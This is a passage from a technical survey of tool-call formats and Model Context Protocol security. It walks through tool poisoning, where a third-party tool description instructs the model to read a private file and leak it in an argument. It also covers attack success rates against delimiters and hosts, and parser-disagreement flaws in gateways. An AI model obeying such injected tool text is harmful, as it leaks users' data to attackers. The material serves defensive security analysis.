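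Because values are not escaped, the parser ends each one at the first closing tag, even if that tag is part of the text being passed. It may then drop the remaining text or read it as another argument. As in SQL injection, the parser treats data as syntax. Escaping would prevent this, but the model would again have to escape long programs correctly. OpenHands limits the harm by rejecting arguments that the tool's schema doesn't list. It also rejects undeclared tool names, a check that Czapla found missing elsewhere, and converts numbers and lists with functions that cannot run code, unlike the `eval` in vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser.

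The worked example in OpenHands's prompt, which is meant to show the model the correct format, contains a broken call. The opening tag for a shell command appears twice, and OpenHands's parser would treat the second tag as part of the command.

Some applications allow only one call per reply, which simplifies approval because a person or guard has only one action to consider. The parser still needs a rule for replies that contain more than one. OpenHands takes the first complete call it finds, so if the model quotes a call from a file before making its own, OpenHands runs the quoted call instead of the real one. A parser that collects every call would run both. Returning an error for any reply with more than one call is safer than either approach, but it requires an extra request.

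Developers also have to choose between repairing a malformed call and rejecting it. *Agent loops on malformed tool-call JSON*, a bug report on one agent, describes a parser that silently dropped calls with the wrong field names. The model received no result, treated the call as failed, and repeated it until a repetition limit stopped the loop. It is better to report a format error, as Ambi, a Rust library for agents, does when it cannot parse a call's JSON. According to Ambi's *Tool Parser* documentation, the error prompts the model to correct itself on the next turn. The library does try to recover JSON that breaks off early.

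Lenient parsing is harmless when no tool runs. The scoring program in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tries one notation after another until it finds a call, and accepts six names for the field that holds the tool's name. A benchmark does this so that formatting mistakes don't obscure what the model chose to do. An agent that used the same parser would run tools based on the parser's guesses.

### PDE-Agents and its four-pass parser

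*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes a system at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology that sets up and runs physics simulations from requests in ordinary language. Its models run on local hardware and differ in how they write tool calls. Llama 4 Scout's calls arrive in the structured field from which the agent framework, LangChain, reads tool calls. The Qwen 2.5-Coder models write theirs as JSON in the reply's text, which LangChain doesn't check for them.

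The system therefore has a routine that searches the text in four passes:

1. It tries to parse the entire reply as JSON.
2. It extracts JSON from a code block.
3. It takes the first passage enclosed in braces.
4. It repairs JSON that breaks off early by adding closing brackets, and falls back on regular expressions.

The first pass is fairly conservative because a reply that consists entirely of a call is unlikely to be explaining one. The second is riskier because models use code blocks to show examples to users. The third can treat a JSON object anywhere in a paragraph as a call, including one that the model copied from a document. ZeroClaw's developers removed this behaviour.

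The fourth pass can also change what a call does. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off the text in the middle of the number 12, LangChain's parser for incomplete JSON closed the object and returned 1. In a simulation, a similar error might shorten a run from 100 seconds to 10, and the shortened number would still fit the schema.

Qwen3-Coder-Next sometimes encodes its arguments twice, so that a JSON object arrives as a string containing JSON. A separate helper detects such strings and decodes them repeatedly until it reaches the object. All of the system's tools use this helper, whichever model made the call.

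A tool that saves a settings file should receive the file's contents as a string, even if those contents are JSON. If the tool unwraps the string into named fields after a guard has checked it, the guard has checked only a single piece of text, not the fields the tool uses. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that models are good at preserving unusual structure inside such strings. When asked to copy a settings object exactly into a string argument, models kept a repeated key in 81 of 86 calls, but no model wrote a repeated key into the call itself. They recommend parsing the call once, including any JSON text within it, and giving the tool that same parsed result.

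The parser's four passes make PDE-Agents more reliable. Without them, the Qwen 2.5-Coder models could not use tools in this framework, and the same tool code now works across model families. Adhikari and colleagues report that 97.8% of 1,369 simulation runs succeeded, but they don't measure how much the parser contributed. They present the parser as a compatibility measure and report no attack on it. The risk is smaller than in a general-purpose agent, because the simulation agent's nine tools check, run and inspect simulations. But the system indexes papers and web documents in a database its agents can search, so text written by outsiders can reach the models.

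A narrower design would keep much of the benefit. The application can check which model it is running, so it could search reply text only for the Qwen models that need it and leave the fallback off for Llama 4 Scout. It could accept a call only when the JSON makes up the whole reply and names a declared tool, and ask the model to try again when the JSON is incomplete. Some extra requests would matter little in a system that already allows its simulation agent up to 25 steps.

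### Tags in the model's input

Developers also invent tags for text that the model reads. Some tags mark trusted notes, such as the reminders that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inserts into the conversation, but a web page could contain the same tags. Developers use other tags to mark untrusted content, hoping that the model will read it without following any instructions in it.

The best-known method of the second kind is Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024. *RAISED* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the application wraps every tool result in delimiters and tells the model, in the system prompt, not to follow instructions between them. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), Spotlighting originally cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, but Hines and colleagues warned that attackers who know a fixed marking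 scheme can imitate it.

Later tests used attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Spotlighting held AgentDojo's fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but human participants produced 265 successful attacks against it. They produced 178 against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In a small experiment, *CounterSteer* (2026) tested 24 wordings of an attack on each of 18 cases. By the looser of its two measures, at least one wording worked in every case, with or without delimiters. The delimiters lowered the share of successful attempts only from 70.8% to 59.5%.

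This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify who is speaking more by style than by role tags. If a model gives little weight to tags it met throughout training, a developer has little reason to expect it to give more weight to tags introduced in a single sentence of the prompt. Delimiters are easy to add and stop simple attacks, but an attacker who can try a few dozen wordings will often get past them.

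Escaping can prevent outsiders from forging the tags. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines Handlebars, a template engine that many web developers use and that escapes HTML by default. HTML escaping replaces angle brackets, so the text of report.txt could no longer close an XML-style tag around it. It does not change square brackets, so it would not protect an application whose tags use those. It also cannot stop the model from obeying a plainly worded request inside an intact pair of tags.

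Tags also have to stay with the text they describe. ZeroClaw wraps tool results in tags when a provider lacks function calling, and it stores parts of conversations as memory. ZeroClaw's *Commit Graph* (2026) records a March 2026 fix for old results that returned in later sessions without the calls that produced them. The agent now strips such results from earlier turns and skips stored memories that contain them.

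Training may protect a model better than prompting does. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes training data that surrounds content from outside tools with a security notice and special markers, so that the model learns to treat it as untrusted. The data also presents tool results in many other styles, from code blocks to ReAct's observation lines, to prepare the model for applications that invent their own. This training may help the model handle unfamiliar formats, but it also teaches the model that genuine tool results can take almost any form, which could make forged ones harder to recognise.

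## The Model Context Protocol: what it separates and what it mixes

The formats described so far carry calls between a model and an application. MCP carries them between the application and its tools, which are often third-party programs. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that a developer could write a tool once and any AI application could use it.

### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or someone else's. The host creates one client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. An assistant connected to a file server and a weather server therefore has one host, two clients and two servers.

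Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy, user consent and the boundaries between servers. The host keeps the full conversation. As a design principle, servers should not be able to read all of it or "see into" each other.

The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for calling functions in another program by exchanging JSON. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, a client sends `tools/list` to get each tool's name, description and schema, and `tools/call` to run a tool. In the running example, the client sends this request (without some version and capability fields that every request must carry):

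```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "report.txt" }
  }
}
```

The server opens the file and replies with the same `id`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Sales rose by 4% in the third quarter." }
    ],
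    "isError": false
  }
}
```

### MCP runs on top of the other formats

The model never receives these messages. The Model Context Protocol documentation limits the protocol to exchanging context and adds that it "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs". The host still has to talk to the model in the provider's format, so one call passes through both:

1. The client fetches the file server's tools, and the host merges them with the tools from its other servers.
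2. The host rewrites each declaration for the provider. Example code from the Model Context Protocol project does this for Claude by copying `inputSchema` into `input_schema`.
3. The model makes its call through the provider's template and parser, as it would without MCP.
4. The host receives the parsed call, finds the client whose server offers `read_file`, and has it send `tools/call`.
5. The host puts the returned text into a tool result in the provider's format and sends the conversation back to the model.

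MCP standardises only the exchanges with the server. A host that runs Qwen3-Coder on vLLM depends on the same chat template and tool-call parser whether its tools come from MCP or from its own code.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) host sometimes has to change a tool's name before passing it to a model provider, although MCP's *Build your first client* says that the name, description and schema map one-to-one onto any provider's tool definition. MCP allows dots in tool names, as in `admin.tools.list`, while Anthropic accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. Two servers may also both offer a tool called `search`. MCP recommends adding a server identifier to the name, and warns against using the name a server gives itself because another server may have the same one. If the host converts a name back incorrectly, the call goes to the wrong server.

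A model provider can also act as the MCP client. Anthropic's *MCP connector* lets a developer name remote servers in an API request and list which of their tools to allow or block. The developer then has no client code that could inspect a call before it reaches the server.

### What the message structure protects

MCP separates calls from text more firmly than tags in a prompt do. It sends the text of report.txt inside a JSON string, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped. Even if the file contains a valid `tools/call` request, the client reads it as part of the string. The client doesn't search the text for a pattern that marks a call, and there is no closing tag that text in the file could match.

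The server can also check each call mechanically. It returns a protocol error if the tool's name is unknown. If the arguments don't fit the schema, it returns an ordinary result marked as an error, which the model can read before trying again. In the Model Context Protocol guide's weather example, the tool expects a two-letter state code, so the server rejects "California" before running the tool's code.

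The server has to make these checks, whatever the host does. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client, including one that doesn't use AI. Its examples include a server that hides a tool from some users but runs it for anyone who calls it by name. Czapla found the same mistake in client libraries.

All of this assumes that the programs handling a message parse its JSON the same way, but gateways and software kits do not always do so.

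### Third-party text in the model's context

The JSON structure ends at the host. The model has to read a tool's description to choose when to call the tool, and the result to answer the user. Both are text that the server's operator wrote or passed on.

OpenAI and Anthropic both put tool descriptions in the system prompt, and Anthropic places them before the developer's own instructions. A stranger who runs an MCP server can therefore write text that appears among the instructions models are trained to obey first. The contents of report.txt, by comparison, arrive in a user message or a tool result.

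MCP partly addresses the problem with tool results by letting a server declare an output schema and return a `structuredContent` field that fits it. A field that must be a number cannot hold a sentence addressed to the model, so a host that passed only such fields to the model would give an attacker little opportunity to insert instructions. But the MCP client guide tells developers to add `content`, the free-form part, to the conversation. Error messages can also carry an attacker's text, because clients should pass them to the model so that it can correct its mistakes.

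Servers can also attach annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. A guard might use these to decide which calls need a person's approval. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains on its blog that every annotation is only a hint, and the specification requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they don't trust. A client can comply by ignoring annotations, but ignoring tool descriptions would make the tools unusable.

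The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and sanitize their outputs (they "must"). It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them, and validate results before the model sees them (they "should"). A malicious server can ignore its requirements, so protection against it depends on the client's checks, which are optional.

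### Tool poisoning

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that exploit this gap. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as indirect prompt injection in which the malicious instructions are placed in a tool's metadata, such as its description or parameters.

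Suppose a user who already has the file server adds a stranger's server that converts currencies. Besides explaining the tool, the converter's description contains an instruction for the model to fetch a private file and include its text in one of the tool's arguments. The client accepts the declaration because the description is a valid string and the schema is valid. The host translates the declaration for the provider, and the instruction is in the model's context before the user types anything.

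The user then asks for a price in euros. If the model follows the description, it first calls `read_file` on the trusted file server. The call is well-formed, and the host runs it if the agent may read that path. The model then calls the converter and puts the file's contents in a text argument that the attacker declared for this purpose. The client sends the arguments to the stranger's server, as it would for any call, and the server returns a correct conversion.

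In this example, the model carried data between the two servers because the host had put text from both in one context. Neither server accessed the other directly. MCP's intended separation between servers kept their messages apart but did not extend to the prompt.

A guard could stop this attack at the converter call, since converting currency doesn't require a file's text. However, a person approving calls may miss the attack. Huang and colleagues found that the approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full.

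The attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. Willison warned in April 2025 that a malicious server can interfere with calls to a trusted one when both are connected to the same agent. He also described tools that become malicious after the user has approved them. MCP lets a server change its tool list at any time, and the change notification only prompts the client to fetch the list again.

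An attacker first has to get the user to connect to the server. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. An attacker whose program is installed this way might not need tool poisoning, because without a sandbox the program can usually read the user's files itself. Poisoning is more useful to the attacker when the server is remote or the data is in an account that only the agent can reach.

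Huang and colleagues summarise a larger test, MCPTox, which ran on 20 models with 45 live servers and 1,312 malicious cases. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused less than 3% of the time. Those models are now old. The test varied the model, so it doesn't show how much the host application matters.

### Seven clients and four poisoned tools

Huang and colleagues set out to answer that question in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They ran a malicious server on their own machine, connected seven applications to it, and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. (They call the applications clients, but MCP's term is hosts.) Four poisoned tools each tried one attack: reading private files, recording the user's other tool calls, showing a link with a disguised destination, and downloading and running a script.

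They rated a result unsafe if the attack finished undetected, partial if it ran with warnings or limits, and safe if something prevented it:

| Application | Model | Private files | Recording calls | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | safe | partial | safe | safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | safe | safe | partial | safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | partial | safe | safe | safe |
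| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | partial | partial | safe | partial |
| Cursor | several, by default setting | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The paper's summary gives attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. These rates count only unsafe results, and by that measure Continue, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow also scored 0%. If partial results count as failures, five of the seven applications failed exactly one test each. Cursor therefore did much worse than the rest, Langflow was somewhere in between, and the other five differed little.

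Even that ranking is based on only four tests per application, with no repeat runs reported. One different answer would change an application's score by 25 points. Some ratings are also debatable. Claude Desktop got its partial rating because the recording tool stayed available and would run if the user asked for it, but this is normal for a tool. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script "when explicitly instructed", and the paper does not make clear whether that instruction came from the poisoned description or from the testers.

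### How one protocol gave such different results

The model probably explains much of the difference. Three applications used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of their 12 results was unsafe. One of them, Continue, had no injection detection and did not check descriptions when it registered a tool, yet it did as well as Claude Desktop. Huang and colleagues attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusals. Cursor chose among several models, and the paper doesn't identify which ones followed the poisoned tools' instructions.

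The paper nevertheless concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. It bases this on the claim that every application except Gemini CLI used the same model, but its list of tested versions contradicts this for Cursor, Cline and Langflow. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to run all seven applications with one model, many times each.

The host still made some difference. Claude Desktop and Claude Code used the same model, but Claude Desktop refused to read the private files, while Claude Code got only a partial rating. The disguised link failed in Claude Code and Gemini CLI because they run in a terminal, where the researchers say such links could not be produced. Continue created the link but showed the real address when the user hovered over it. Cline displayed the arguments of a tool call most fully, and it warned the user about the injection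 in the file-reading test.

MCP lets the host decide matters such as which model to use, its system prompt, which files the model can reach and what the user sees before approving a call. The protocol delivered the same poisoned description to seven applications in the same form, but did not control how they handled it.

None of the seven products thoroughly checked tool descriptions at registration. Five checked only the basic structure, and two did some further checking. Huang and colleagues recommend scanning descriptions for suspicious content, signing tool definitions, and refusing changes unless the tool is registered again, but they didn't test these measures. Refusing changes would stop a tool from turning malicious after approval but would not help with one that was malicious from the start. An attacker can evade a scanner that looks for certain words by phrasing the request differently.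 The tested versions are more than a year old, so the ratings are a poor guide to the same products today.

### Three weaknesses claimed in the protocol itself

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot argued that MCP's security problems are architectural, so fixing individual programs cannot remove them. They identified three weaknesses in the specification.

One complaint is that servers declare their own capabilities and nobody verifies them. According to the paper, a server that first claims only to provide data could later ask the host's model to generate text. In the paper's example declaration, the server lists this feature, called sampling, among its capabilities. But in the Model Context Protocol specification, the client declares support for sampling, and both sides must respect what the other has declared. A host that never offers sampling therefore need not answer such a request. The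 broader complaint is sound, because nothing in MCP proves that a tool does what its description says.

Another weakness concerns sampling, in which a server sends text for the host's model to complete. The server can label this text as coming from the user, and Maloyan and Namiot found that Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue gave no visual sign that such messages came from a server. This weakness may disappear along with sampling, which the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists as proposed for deprecation in the July 2026 revision.

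The last is the lack of isolation between servers. A result from one server can influence calls to another because the model reads both in the same context, as in the currency example. Maloyan and Namiot accept that this is deliberate, because it lets an agent read a settings file from one server and then query a database on another, but they object that users are never asked to consent to it.

To measure the protocol's effect, they wrapped tools from existing benchmarks in MCP servers and compared them with direct calls to equivalent tools. They kept the injected text and the prompting the same. Of the 847 attack scenarios, 312 came from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, and they wrote the other 137 themselves. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. These are the attack success rates in per cent, including those for their proposed extension, AttestMCP:

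| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4 | 52.1 | 14.2 |
| From one server to another | 19.7 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
| Through sampling | not applicable | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Overall | 26.4 | 52.8 | 12.4 |

The increase for instructions in retrieved data is hard to explain. If the tools, the injected text and the prompts were the same, the model should have received nearly the same tokens with and without MCP, because the host translates everything into the provider's format. The MCP wrappers may have changed the notation of the tool results, and Edelman and colleagues found that notation can decide whether an attack works. Maloyan and Namiot don't report comparing the final prompts, so readers can't tell from their figures whether the protocol or the formatting caused the increase.

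### What AttestMCP adds

AttestMCP requires each server to hold a certificate, signed by a recognised authority, that lists its capabilities. Every message carries a code, computed with a secret key, that shows who sent it and that nobody altered it. Each message also carries a timestamp and a one-time number so that nobody can resend it later. The host labels sampling requests with the server they came from, and asks the user before data moves from one server to another. AttestMCP adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, far less than a model's response time.

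Signatures prove where a message came from, but they don't make its text harmless. A certified server can still offer a poisoned tool, and Maloyan and Namiot list this among the attacks that AttestMCP does not address. The drop in attacks through retrieved data, from 47.8% to 18.4%, is therefore surprising. The paper doesn't measure the parts of the extension separately across all the attacks, so the cause is unclear.

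Isolation between servers probably did much of the work. In a separate comparison, Maloyan and Namiot measured what it costs in completed tasks:

| Data flow between servers | Attack success (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in MCP | 61.3 | 94.2 |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7 | 87.4 |
| Forbidden | 8.7 | 61.8 |

According to the paper, AttestMCP prompts the user by default, which corresponds to the middle row. Yet its reported success rate for attacks between servers is 8.7%, the same as the figure for forbidding the flow. If the evaluation used the strict setting to reach the overall rate of 12.4%, agents also became unable to complete about a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

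Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read every approval request carefully, though they acknowledge that many would click "Allow" out of habit. They did not test attackers who try to get around AttestMCP.

### Architecture or implementation?

The seven-client test is evidence against a strong version of Maloyan and Namiot's claim, in which the protocol's architecture determines whether attacks succeed. All seven applications follow the protocol, but one obeyed every poisoned tool while most of the others resisted nearly all of them, without AttestMCP or any other change to MCP.

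Every MCP host has to pass third-party tool descriptions to a model, and the protocol provides no way to tell an honest description from a poisoned one. The applications that resisted poisoned descriptions did so largely because their models declined to follow them, and an attacker with better wording might have succeeded. The design therefore exposes every host to this attack, but the damage depends on the model and the host.

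Maloyan and Namiot anticipate the objection that hosts could simply display better warnings. They answer that results will be uneven if the specification leaves this to each developer, and that a requirement would remove the discretion. Cursor's results support their answer. A requirement works best for things that software can carry out exactly, such as labelling a message with its origin or asking for approval again when a tool's definition changes, but no specification can make a model recognise a malicious sentence.

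Shared context is also a problem outside MCP. An application that declares its own ten functions through OpenAI's API puts all their results into one conversation, so a poisoned web page returned by one function can influence calls to the other nine. AgentDojo measured such attacks before MCP existed.

### Function calling compared with MCP

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) got the opposite ranking when they compared the two approaches earlier in *Bridging AI and Software Security*. They tested 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, using banking and healthcare tools and the default settings from official documentation. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each attack had worked, and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300 cases. Overall, 73.5% of attacks succeeded against function calling and 62.59% against MCP.

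The ranking depends on the type of attack:

| Attack success (%) | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the model, such as prompt injection | 59 | 68.28 |
| Attacks on the software, such as altered tool lists or arguments | 87.98 | 57 |
| Overall | 73.5 | 62.59 |

The overall figures are very close to the averages of the two rows above them, so they give both types of attack equal weight. MCP would do worse overall than function calling if attacks on the model made up more than about 77% of the total. The top row is the relevant one for someone worried mainly about instructions hidden in web pages, and function calling did better in that row.

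The figures for attacks on the software have a more basic problem, which is that MCP's apparent advantage may come from where Gasmi and colleagues placed the attacker. They treat function calling and MCP as alternatives. One of their attacks on function calling intercepts the request to the provider and changes its list of tools, and they rate MCP as only conditionally vulnerable to this. But an MCP host usually sends its merged tool list to the provider in the same kind of request, so an attacker who can alter that request should be able to alter the list too.

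Some of the numbers also conflict. For attacks with a single step, one part of the paper gives success rates of 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, while another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. The results for longer attacks do not fit the paper's own definition, under which a chain succeeds only if every step does:

```text
success(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × ... × P(step k | earlier steps)
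```

A product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors. For a five-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. Yet in the function-calling tests on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, single steps succeeded 35% of the time and five-step chains 95%. The judge may have counted a chain as successful when only part of it succeeded. Either way, the reported rates of 91–96% for long chains probably don't measure what the formula defines.

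Maloyan and Namiot's later comparison is better controlled because it reuses public benchmarks and tries to hold the tools constant. The two studies differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success, so it is not surprising that they disagree. A decisive test would give the model identical text in both conditions, as Zhan and colleagues did for reserved tokens, and change only how the call reaches the tool. Prompt injection should then work equally often in both, and any difference would have to come from the software around the model.

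Both studies put equivalent malicious content into both set-ups, so they also leave out what is probably the most important difference in practice, which is who controls the tool descriptions. With function calling, developers usually write the descriptions themselves, but MCP makes it easy to connect tools whose descriptions a stranger wrote and can later change. A company that uses MCP only for servers it runs itself has little of this added risk, although its tools' results may still contain text from outsiders.

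## Gateways and software kits that read the same call differently

MCP's separation of calls from text depends on each JSON tool call having only one meaning. But several programs parse each call on its way to the tool, and JSON leaves some choices to the parser. Two components can therefore read the same bytes as different messages, which is called parser disagreement. If those components are the guard and the executor, the guard may approve one action while the executor carries out another.

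A single `read_file` call can pass through five parsers, one each in the gateway, the client library, the agent framework, the guard and the MCP server. Different teams usually write these programs, often in different languages and with different JSON libraries.

### What JSON leaves open

Parsers agree on ordinary calls. They differ on unusual ones, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz explain, because the JSON standard either sets no firm rule or leaves the matter to the schema:

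| In the call | Some programs | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| A field appears twice | keep the last copy | keep the first, or reject the call |
| A field name has different capitals | treat it as the declared field | treat it as another field |
| A whole number is very large | keep every digit | round it, or reject the call |
| An optional field is missing | fill in the schema's default | leave it out |
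| A field is not in the schema | pass it on | drop it, or reject the call |

The JSON standard's only guidance on repeated fields is that names "SHOULD be unique". JavaScript keeps the last copy. Programs in Go, a popular language for server software, often copy JSON into a structure with fixed fields. Go's standard library ignores capitalization when it matches names to those fields, so `Path` would fill the field `path`.

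Large numbers cause trouble because many programs store them in a 64-bit floating-point format with 53 significant binary digits. Above 2^53, this format cannot represent every whole number:

```text
2^53     = 9,007,199,254,740,992   stored exactly
2^53 + 1 = 9,007,199,254,740,993   rounds to 9,007,199,254,740,992
```

Two long account numbers that differ only in the last digit can become the same number in one program and stay distinct in the next.

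Missing or extra fields can matter too. Suppose `read_file` had an optional field, `follow_links`, that defaulted to true and let it follow shortcuts to files in other folders. If the model left the field out, a guard that ignores defaults would treat the call as a harmless request for a file in an open folder, but an executor that fills in the default might follow a shortcut out of that folder. Similarly, if the schema did not set `additionalProperties` to false, the guard might check `path` and miss an extra field that the executor uses.

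### HTTP request smuggling

Web servers have had the same kind of failure for two decades. Requests often reach a server through a proxy, which sends many visitors' requests over one connection. HTTP has two ways to state where a request ends. If the proxy relies on one and the server on the other, the server may treat the tail of one request as the start of a new one, which the proxy never checked. Linhart, Klein and colleagues described this as HTTP request smuggling in 2005. The HTTP standard already specified which of the two takes precedence, but not every program followed it, and James Kettle of PortSwigger was still reporting new cases in 2019.

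Such failures have also occurred with JSON. In 2017, two parsers in the CouchDB database handled a repeated field differently, which let ordinary users make themselves administrators.

### From the MCP Go kit to Envoy AI Gateway

The MCP project publishes official software kits (SDKs) in several languages for building clients and servers. The Go kit parsed messages with Go's standard library, which ignored capitalization in field names. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, which makes names case-sensitive, and the Python and TypeScript kits respected this. According to OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), a proxy that looked for exact field names could therefore miss a field that the Go kit would accept. The advisory came out in February 2026 as CVE-2026-27896. Version 1.3.1 of the Go kit fixed the flaw by replacing Go's standard decoder with a case-sensitive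 one, segmentio/encoding.

The replacement also had a flaw. It ignored a null character, which is normally invisible, at the end of a field name, so it treated some names as identical that other parsers treated as different. If a message contained two such names, the later value replaced the earlier one. OSV's advisory on this flaw, *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), appeared three weeks after the first advisory. The decoder's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.4, which the Go kit adopted in version 1.4.1. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec reported both flaws.

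Meanwhile, the original problem also affected Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source gateway that read MCP messages with the Go kit's parser and with Sonic, a fast JSON library from ByteDance that also ignores capitalization by default. GCVE's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory of 19 May, explains that the gateway then rewrote each message with standard field names. A value that an earlier proxy had ignored, because its field name wasn't a real MCP name, could therefore reach the tool server under the correct name. The server received a message with valid field names, so a strict parser there would not have helped.

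Version 0.6.0 fixed this flaw. Doyensec attributed the first part of the problem to the Go kit, but updating the kit would not have been enough while Sonic also ignored capitalization. The firm recommended that the gateway match names exactly, reject unknown fields in the parts of a message that the protocol reserves, and avoid rewriting messages unnecessarily.

Vulnerability databases give these flaws different severity scores. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896*, the US government's record, lists the first Go kit flaw at 7.0 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) rates it 9.1. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) rates the Envoy flaw 3.7. Each score covers a single component, but the harm here depends on the components around it. Ignoring capitalization does little damage if nothing upstream checks the message, or if the program that checks it ignores capitalization too.

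### Tool calls that become web requests

Agentgateway, another open-source gateway, had a fault in how it wrote calls out. It can turn an MCP call into a request to an ordinary web API, using the API's published description, which is written in a notation called OpenAPI. It places each argument in the path of the web address, in the query string after the question mark, or in a header. In the running example, `report.txt` might become the last part of an address.

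Slashes and question marks are ordinary characters in a JSON string but have special meanings in a web address. The official advisory, GCVE's *Agentgateway is missing parameter sanitization in MCP to OpenAPI conversion* (2026), reports that the gateway did not sanitise the values, so an argument could add path or query parameters or extra headers. A guard could approve `path` as a single string, and the web service would still receive a request with added parts.

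*Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes the repair in version 0.12.0. The gateway now encodes special characters in path and query values. It accepts only headers that the API's description declares, and arguments can no longer overwrite protected or existing headers. The researcher spacewander, who reported the flaw, found the same mistake in three other gateways: Higress, LiteLLM and Unla. Using different languages and HTTP software did not protect the four projects, because any program that converts JSON into web addresses has to handle the same special characters.

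| Advisory | Component | Cause | Published (2026) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27896 | MCP Go kit | ignored capitals in field names | February | 1.3.1 |
| GHSA-v2x6-wwfw-r2rq | agentgateway | did not sanitise values in web requests | March | 0.12.0 |
| GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj | MCP Go kit | ignored a null character after a field name | March | 1.4.1 |
| GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg | Envoy AI Gateway | ignored capitals, then rewrote the message | May | 0.6.0 |

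Even when every parser is correct, a gateway's policy can check something different from what the gateway sends. Guan found that agentgateway's policies inspected long requests only up to a size limit, although the gateway forwarded the whole request. A policy could not detect the truncation. Since version 1.4.0, the full-body field is available to a policy only if the body fits within the limit. A rule that denies certain requests still lets a request through when the rule cannot be evaluated. The documentation recommends rules that a request must pass instead.

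The same version fixed a more serious flaw, scored 8.1, that could make the gateway apply one route's policy to a call but send the call over another route's open connection. MCP's message headers and bodies can conflict in a similar way.

### Translation between provider formats

Gateways also translate between the formats of different model providers. Writing a separate translator for each pair of formats soon becomes impractical, because N formats make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Four formats need 6 translators, and ten need 45. *LLM-Rosetta* (Ding, 2026) instead converts every message into a neutral format and then into the target format, so each provider needs only one converter. Argonne National Laboratory uses the software in a gateway through which its researchers use OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

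Ding found that the formats differ mostly in syntax and express much the same things. The differences are still awkward to handle. For example, when responses arrive in pieces, OpenAI's Chat Completions sends only the new text each time, while Google sends the entire response so far. Further problems appeared during thirteen test releases of the Argonne gateway, including errors in how the software assembled a tool call's arguments from such pieces.

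Some settings have no equivalent in the target format. LLM-Rosetta drops Anthropic's cache settings when it translates a request for Google, and records a warning that a developer may never read. Losing a cache setting costs only money, but losing a security setting would be worse. The neutral tool definition that Ding describes has fields for a name, a description, a schema and a type, but none for strict mode. Developers who rely on strict mode should check that it is still on after translation.

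LLM-Rosetta passed all 1,364 of its tests, and converting a message to the neutral format and back reproduced the original when the software kept provider-specific details. But the tests compare messages after a parser has turned them into data structures, when only one copy of a repeated field is left. They therefore cannot show which copy the parser kept or whether the next program would have kept the other. Only ten of the tests convert messages from one provider's format to another's.

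### How often parsers disagree

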